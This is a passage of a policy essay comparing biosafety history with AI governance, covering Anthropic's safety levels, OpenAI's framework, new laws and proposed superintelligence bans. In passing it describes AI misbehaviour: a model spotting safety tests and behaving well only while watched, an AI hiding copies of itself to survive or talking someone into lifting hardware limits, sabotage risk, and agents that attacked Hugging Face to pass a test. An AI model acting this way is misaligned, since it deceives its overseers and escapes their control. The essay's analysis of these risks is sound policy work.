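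In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, these measures worked mainly through funding. The order separately told officials to propose how to handle research the government did not fund.

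### Applying the model to AI

Biologists had avoided disaster, but Gallagher, writing in Nautilus, concluded from the lapses of 2014 that "even our most diligent precautions are always fallible". He thought superintelligence might be the best example of a technology where it is "better to be safe than sorry". Ten years later the historian Luis Campos, who was organising a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, told Distillations that he saw the controversy reflected in the debate over AI. He valued the conference less for its rules than for the way experts who did not know the answer disagreed openly and changed their minds.

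Others have tried to repeat the moratorium. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited gain-of-function research as an example of work that society had paused before. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* compares it with the 1974 letter and observes that both times a fairly specific worry soon came to represent much wider political and spiritual ones. The article welcomed caution but predicted "plenty of time" to work out how to behave responsibly, which is harder to believe after the events of July 2026.

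Whether the biological model suits AI depends partly on how the hazard spreads. Bacteria need only food and warmth, and a contagious virus needs only contact between people. A frontier model needs expensive computers, so a stolen copy cannot run anywhere. But software can be copied exactly and sent across the world in minutes, and people may spread a model by publishing it or selling access to it. A capable agent might also obtain computers by itself, whereas a microbe depends on the conditions around it.

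AI experiments are easier to reverse at first, because developers can delete a model and switch off the machines that run it, whereas no one can retrieve bacteria from a river. Developers lose this advantage once outsiders have copies of the model. Escaped laboratory bacteria usually die out because their added genes are a burden to them, but nothing similar would make copies of a useful program disappear. An AI system with the goal of surviving could also hide copies of itself.

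By 1974, biologists had studied *E. coli* for decades and could name the harms they feared, such as a new toxin or untreatable infections. They could also learn safely by doing many experiments on the same weakened strain, using each result to help predict the next. AI developers can inspect every number in a model and rerun it as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a living cell. However, they often discover a new model's abilities only after training it, and a clean safety record with one generation is weaker evidence about a more capable one. Unlike a bacterium, an AI model may also recognise a safety test and behave well only until the test ends.

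In its aims, AI training is closer to gain-of-function research than to Berg's experiment. AI developers set out to make each model more capable, and some of the abilities they want would also make an escape dangerous. Berg was not trying to make a more dangerous virus, so any new danger would have been a side effect.

This makes it hard to find an AI equivalent of the weakened strain. Scientists could cripple *E. coli* without spoiling their experiments because they did not need it to survive in a gut. Developers could try to build a model that runs only on special hardware or knows nothing about breaking into computers. The hardware restriction seems the closer match, since it need not make the model less intelligent, but a model might persuade or trick someone into removing it. Removing the knowledge would make the model less useful, because writing and repairing complicated software takes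 most of the skills needed to attack it. A narrow system that predicts protein shapes would be much easier to make safe in this way, but the companies are not trying to build that kind of system.

Commercial pressure is probably the greatest difference. Most of the scientists who stopped in 1974 worked at universities on public money and had no products to sell. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled in value as soon as they went on sale in October 1980, after NIH had relaxed most of its rules. Investors therefore put in large sums when scientists already had evidence that the work was safe. AI companies were competing for customers and investors well before they had comparable evidence. No leading AI company stopped training for the six months requested in the 2023 letter, whereas every laboratory observed the 1974 moratorium.

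## Anthropic's safety levels, modelled on biosafety levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that divided AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the four biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). More capable models would need stricter precautions, and the company promised to stop training if its precautions did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Like a biosafety level, an ASL was strictly a set of precautions, but Anthropic expected people to use the term for models too, as in "an ASL-3 model".

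| Level | Models it covered | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Claude 2 | Training to refuse harmful requests, basic security, and tests for ASL-3 abilities |
| ASL-3 | Models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat. Experts must try to misuse the model, and fail, before its release. |
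| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined | Anthropic would define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

Anthropic treated the danger of possessing a model separately from the danger of letting people use it. Someone might steal a model, or it might escape while staff were using it, so containment measures had to be ready before training could continue. A second set of measures applied to release, which biologists have less need of because they do not sell the public access to dangerous pathogens.

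### Tests, thresholds and the promise to pause

A model becomes more capable as it trains, and thorough tests take time, so a model could pass a threshold before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous.

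Suppose a model falls just short of the warning point in one test. By the next test its effective compute has quadrupled, so it is at most four times the warning point. The danger begins at six times, so its effective compute could still grow by half (6/4 = 1.5) before reaching that level.

After a warning, Anthropic would continue training only if the containment measures for the next level were in place. If they weren't, it would pause and check whether it had made the test too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

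Reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that one set of its tests was not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because no available technique could predict it with confidence. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic methods of drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the sixfold figure and allowed six months between tests, but kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

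Anthropic had no instrument for measuring how far a model was from a threshold, whereas a biosafety officer can measure whether air is flowing into or out of a laboratory.

### Level 3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied level 3 protections to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but that the company had started preparing for them because it expected later models to reach the threshold.

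The main worry was chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a TIME report that evaluators thought Opus 4 might help novices build bioweapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model could do it. It therefore tightened security around the weights and added classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under level 2.

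Treating an uncertain hazard as real is good biosafety practice, and the scientists at Asilomar did the same. But Anthropic was also changing the standard it was about to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it decided that level 3 security need not protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many users getting round the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. In March it had dropped its promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups. Both arguments are reasonable, but a laboratory that wanted to relax its containment rules a week before receiving Ebola would need somebody else's approval.

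### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy removed most of this structure. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, first that the thresholds had proved much blurrier than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

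Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the evidence was ambiguous and persuaded few people, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The requirements of the higher levels also looked impossible for one company to meet. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

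The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer sets fixed controls for future models. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is contained, much like the safety cases OpenAI later called for. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months and grades itself on a set of public safety goals. One goal was to get better at defeating its own bioweapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early.

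The promise to pause survives in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

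Neither covers the case where a careless rival is close behind Anthropic, which is when the company would find it hardest to stop. A revision in April made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, but it has no obligation to do so in that case.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, the company had taken a stricter position, warning of a race to the bottom and saying that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk acceptable in its own.

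*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change published on the same day, argues that Anthropic never bound itself permanently, because it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the exception stated in the 2023 version was narrow and far removed from ordinary commercial competition. Anthropic imagined loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

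*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objected to the separate framework it had written to comply with the law, which he considered weaker and which had no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Dario Amodei replied by listing choices the company had made, including supporting California's AI safety law, aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that the company had given up a good deal by making them. These choices are evidence that its present leaders sometimes put safety first, but a binding promise is meant for the times when they would rather not.

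Anthropic has since delayed again. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late, and would wait longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

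In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how the company would determine this. The original safety-level thresholds were an attempt to provide one.

### What the latest tests found

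Anthropic still tests its models against thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it released its latest model in two versions on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer restrictions, for organisations that Anthropic has verified.

The table combines the findings for that model with those for two earlier ones, which Anthropic reported in September in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

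| Danger | Threshold or concern | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon | Treated as crossed |
| New weapons (CB-2) | It can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Not crossed |
| Misalignment | It could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Risk "low", raised from "very low" after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests |
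| Automated research | It can replace the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Not crossed |

For the second threshold, teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it.

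He disagreed with the finding on automated research. Doubling the pace of progress is more demanding than it sounds, because AI progress multiplies. If computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Fitting two normal years of progress into one would then require an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI began to help. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

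In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had studied Anthropic's internal data, concluded on 5 November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. He argued that Anthropic could not confidently deny a doubling four days later.

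Anthropic could point out that METR was measuring progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and that the model with the 1.9 estimate was newer than Mythos 5.2. But a range that reaches 3 does not exclude 2, and when Anthropic had similar doubts about Opus 4 in 2025, it acted as if the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

Both of the remaining promises to delay, and the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply only to models that cross this threshold. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its compliance with the policy.

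### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a similar system, the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

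Several parts of this decision resemble biosafety practice. OpenAI assessed the hazard before release, matched its precautions to the rating, and limited the most dangerous work to people it had vetted. In August, before settling on the rating, it had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stronger controls. Its precautions depended on how the model would be used as well as on the model itself, much as biosafety levels depend on the work being done as well as the organism.

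The officer would be startled that OpenAI offered the model to paying customers two days after it received the highest hazard rating. No laboratory would do that with a dangerous organism. OpenAI could reply that customers only send requests to its computers and get back answers. The model's weights stay on those computers, much as a laboratory might publish its results and keep the virus in the freezer. This is a fair reply for a model that only answers questions, but it is weaker for an agent, which can run commands on a customer's machine.

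Millions of strangers can try to get past the safeguards on a public AI model, some of them with great patience, while the airlock of a level 4 laboratory faces no such pressure. The public version of such a model also differs from the weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, so if the safeguards around Fable fail, the abilities behind them are intact.

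### Who sets the levels

Anthropic acknowledged at the start that the largest difference from biology was that the highest biosafety levels are for particular pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. For Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared AI models to cars that might gain a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost, with each new version. A virologist who orders a sample of Ebola knows which laboratory it needs before it arrives. Tests during training were supposed to give AI developers a similar warning, but the tests depended on the margin that Anthropic could not measure.

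The other large difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI write their own safety levels, run most of the tests, interpret the results and then sell the model. Public bodies write the American biosafety manual, and although the manual is advisory, its users rarely have a product at stake when they choose a level. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must also register with the government and accept inspections. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were sensible, and some gave outsiders more of a role, but the company needed no outside permission for any of them.

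Developers reply that fixed rules from outside would soon be out of date, and their experience supports this. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for even its board to approve them in advance, and it came to see lists of controls for future models as too rigid. A legislature would be even slower. A law that set the sixfold margin in 2023 would have required companies to meet a number that nobody knew how to calculate.

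This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but it gives little support to letting companies assess their own work, since an outside inspector can use new methods too. Anthropic largely accepts this, and its current policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Laws that add outside checks

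*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that several laws now build on company policies of this kind. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. This makes it easier to catch a company breaking its commitments, but the company still chooses much of what it commits to.

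The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

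The European Commission does not routinely inspect every developer, but it can evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. Biosafety rules are strictest inside the laboratory, whereas the EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The European rules are therefore weakest for unreleased models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

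Illinois has passed a law that requires outside audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028. That is a long wait in a field where Anthropic replaced its system of levels nine months after its first activation.

In the meantime, outsiders depend largely on AI companies inviting them in. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun doing so, but Mowshowitz wrote in December that neither company was giving quite the access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that compulsory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them, unless someone independent could reject a bad report.

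Amodei now wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. He also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. This is close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in 2026, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

These were still proposals in December, and a federal law could also weaken what the states have done. Amodei's essay opposes broad limits on state regulation, but according to Calvin, a draft bill Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. If Congress passes a similar bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

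## The ban on biological weapons and proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Safety levels and outside audits let AI development continue with precautions. Some researchers and politicians instead want governments to ban the most dangerous part, the development of superintelligence, as a 1972 treaty banned biological weapons. That treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly violated it on an enormous scale. Supporters of a similar ban on superintelligence have to explain how it would prevent such violations.

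### What the convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up equipment designed to deliver these germs and toxins as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war, and many countries had reserved the right to retaliate with them.

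The convention has to allow peaceful work because medicine needs the same organisms that weapons use. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb, so the ban depends largely on purpose, which an inspector can't determine by examining the organisms. A treaty on superintelligence with the same exemption would forbid almost nothing, because nearly every AI developer has a peaceful purpose. It also would not address the worry that a superintelligence might act against its makers' wishes.

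A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol that would have made countries declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and the convention still had no inspectors 25 years later.

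The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the first day. It then expanded a secret weapons programme, partly hidden inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Western governments were suspicious, especially after the Sverdlovsk leak, but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

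The convention was still worth having. Most members appear to have obeyed it, and no government now openly claims a right to own biological weapons.

### Why states gave up these weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty. Scientists including Matthew Meselson, who later investigated Sverdlovsk, had urged him to do so. The weapons looked like a poor investment because they acted slowly, the wind could carry them the wrong way, and a contagious disease might spread back to the country that released it. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. A ban would help stop poorer countries from acquiring a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and no company stood to lose a large market.

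Most of these reasons do not apply to AI, because companies expect large profits from it and armed forces expect an advantage. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, whether or not a system is superhuman. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins" and that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value."

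Commanders disliked biological weapons because they could not aim them, and the same objection may apply to superintelligence. If people cannot predict or control a superintelligence, it would endanger the country that built it as much as that country's enemies. Aguirre argues that such machines would absorb power rather than grant it. A government that believed him would have a selfish reason to stop, even if it distrusted its rivals. He notes that armies have chosen not to raise cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. But he concedes that attempts to stop great powers from developing a technology they badly want have a poor record.

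The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that whether a ban works depends heavily on what leaders believe. Soviet leaders could read the objections that had persuaded Nixon, but they still built the weapons.

### Three proposals for AI

On 22 October 2025, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined a call to ban superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Aguirre had already published a detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human*. A month after the statement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further and drafted an entire treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*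 (2025).

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who checks | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | No inspectorate | Nothing, though a member may withdraw |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Left open | Broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support |
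| Aguirre | AI systems that use more than 10^27 operations in total, or run faster than 10^20 operations per second | Governments, working through the few companies that make AI chips | A deliberate worldwide decision, once people understand how to proceed safely |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | The United States, China and an international technical body | Agreement between the United States and China that the danger has passed |

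The statement calls for a "prohibition", but it is a moratorium because it includes conditions for lifting the ban. It requires both scientific consensus and public support, which is stricter than in 1974, when either of the two conditions was enough. It does not specify who would decide whether the conditions have been met. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites polling by the organisers in which 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo. However, agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice, so the poll is weak evidence of what people would give up for a ban.

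The statement also doesn't define what counts as developing superintelligence. Each new general-purpose model may be a step towards it, even if the company has no project by that name. Aguirre's plan and the draft treaty avoid this problem by counting the arithmetic operations that go into a model. This is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can apply it before the model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

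### Aguirre's caps, liability and licences

When Aguirre proposed his cap of 10^27 operations in March 2025, no AI system had used that many. His second cap, on speed, equals the output of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It would address the problem in his story of the slow executive by limiting how much a system could do while its overseers were thinking. But the cap only limits operations, so a system that needed fewer of them for each thought could still outpace its overseers by a wider margin.

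Below the caps, he wants the law to discourage systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Their developers would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care, much as owners of wild animals do. Every company responsible for the system would be liable, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Courts could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

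Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so they are little use if it is irreversible. Aguirre accepts this and sees liability as a quick first step, to be followed by licences. Developers of the least capable systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable would have to give numerical guarantees of safety and control before development began.

### The draft treaty

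Scher and colleagues set their limit a thousand times lower, at 10^24 operations, below the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

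People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit. They had published the weights of many of these, and governments cannot recall those copies by treaty.

Countries have accepted arms limits that required them to give up weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to retire thousands of nuclear warheads. But those governments knew what their weapons could do. Scher and colleagues are guessing where AI becomes dangerous, and they deliberately set their proposed limit low.

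Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into buildings that inspectors could visit. A country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft also promises asylum to people who report violations, which is sensible given what the world learned from Pasechnik.

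A serious weakness of the surprise inspections is that the United States or China could block one on its own territory, because each inspection needs unanimous approval from an executive council on which both countries sit. The procedure follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to use their own spies and satellites as well, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

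The draft has no expiry date. Its writers suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a cautious project was ready to proceed under worldwide monitoring. They think this could take decades. A country could leave after 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

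### Why AI might be easier to inspect than biology

A biological weapons programme can start from a single vial and be hidden in an ordinary vaccine factory. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left the factory and track them to their destinations.

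Aguirre also wants chips to do some of the enforcement. Many phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software, and AI chips could use similar features in several ways:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.
- A chip could connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
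- A chip could stop after a set number of operations until it received a new licence. Several governments could share the power to issue licences, so that no single one could let a forbidden run continue.

Chips are scarce enough for this to matter. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors in 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

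Companies can get around such controls. In the same article, a White House official said that another Chinese company had trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. American export limits also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Once it has one, inspectors will no longer be able to rely on a few companies in friendly countries.

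### Why inspection might become harder

The main technical problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At full speed, 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of such progress, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 12 weeks, and after four years in nine days. By then the run would take slightly more than 10^22 operations, close to the level at which it would need no permission.

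If governments kept lowering the limits, the limits would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most current AI models, gave about two years' worth of improvement by itself. A similar discovery could make the limits ineffective before inspectors noticed.

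This is why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and a few hundred may be essential to frontier models, so tracking them is conceivable. However, a few people with ordinary computers might find a different route to superintelligence, and intelligence services could easily miss them. A ban on publishing or pursuing ideas would also heavily restrict people who had harmed nobody, and the writers themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

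Governments may also have waited too long for a treaty focused on training. Scher and colleagues warn that if existing models can do much of AI research, inspectors must control how people use them as well as how they train new ones. They wrote in 2025, before METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A treaty that left such models running on thousands of chips would need the more intrusive inspections its writers had hoped to avoid.

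### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead of a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In their view, a country that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

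They combined it with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. Their strategy does not forbid superintelligence outright, and only a change in the balance of power would end it.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack is easy to recognise, but a rival's training run is much harder to judge from outside. A government might bomb a data centre that was training a harmless model, or overlook a small one where researchers had made a breakthrough. Threatening to bomb data centres also would not prevent an accident in a project that no rival considers dangerous.

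The draft treaty depends on some of the same threats. As a last resort, it would let members sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. The attacker would have to explain its reasons, stop once the danger had passed and accept a review by the council. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence, although many international lawyers deny that this right allows force against an attack that has not begun. Countries would at least know in advance which projects might provoke a strike.

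Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, has become more openly worried about control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his essay of 22 November 2026, in which he wrote that he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a machine a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Deterrence between governments would not solve that problem, because the machine would not be one of them.

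### Resilience, and doubts about the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguished intelligence from power, argue against restricting who can build AI. They say this would give most of the power to a few companies or governments, and a single leaked model could defeat the restrictions. They would rather make society better at absorbing failures. For example, email filters can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

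The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this view. The company stopped the agents without OpenAI's help, and the same defences would be useful against human criminals.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, take far fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even if defences eventually work, there may be a dangerous period before everyone has installed them. Resilience also depends on people still being in charge after a failure. If a loss of control could be permanent, as premise 3 states, they might have nothing left to rebuild. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect failures on that scale because they think AI will spread over decades, leaving people time to adapt.

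LeCun objects to the premise of a ban. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and in 2024 he compared regulating superintelligence with regulating transatlantic jet airliners in 1925. Engineers could not have made such aircraft safe before anyone knew how to build them, and later made them safe through years of gradual improvement. The comparison is fair if each failure is small enough to learn from, as with a single crash. It is less reassuring for a technology whose first serious failure might be too severe to recover from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so with no apparent desire to dominate and were only trying to pass a test.

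### Delayed benefits and rivals who continue

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins its case for continuing AI development with medicine. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre admits that delaying some cures would be "a real cost" of his plan, but he expects narrower systems to provide most of the benefits. One such system, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

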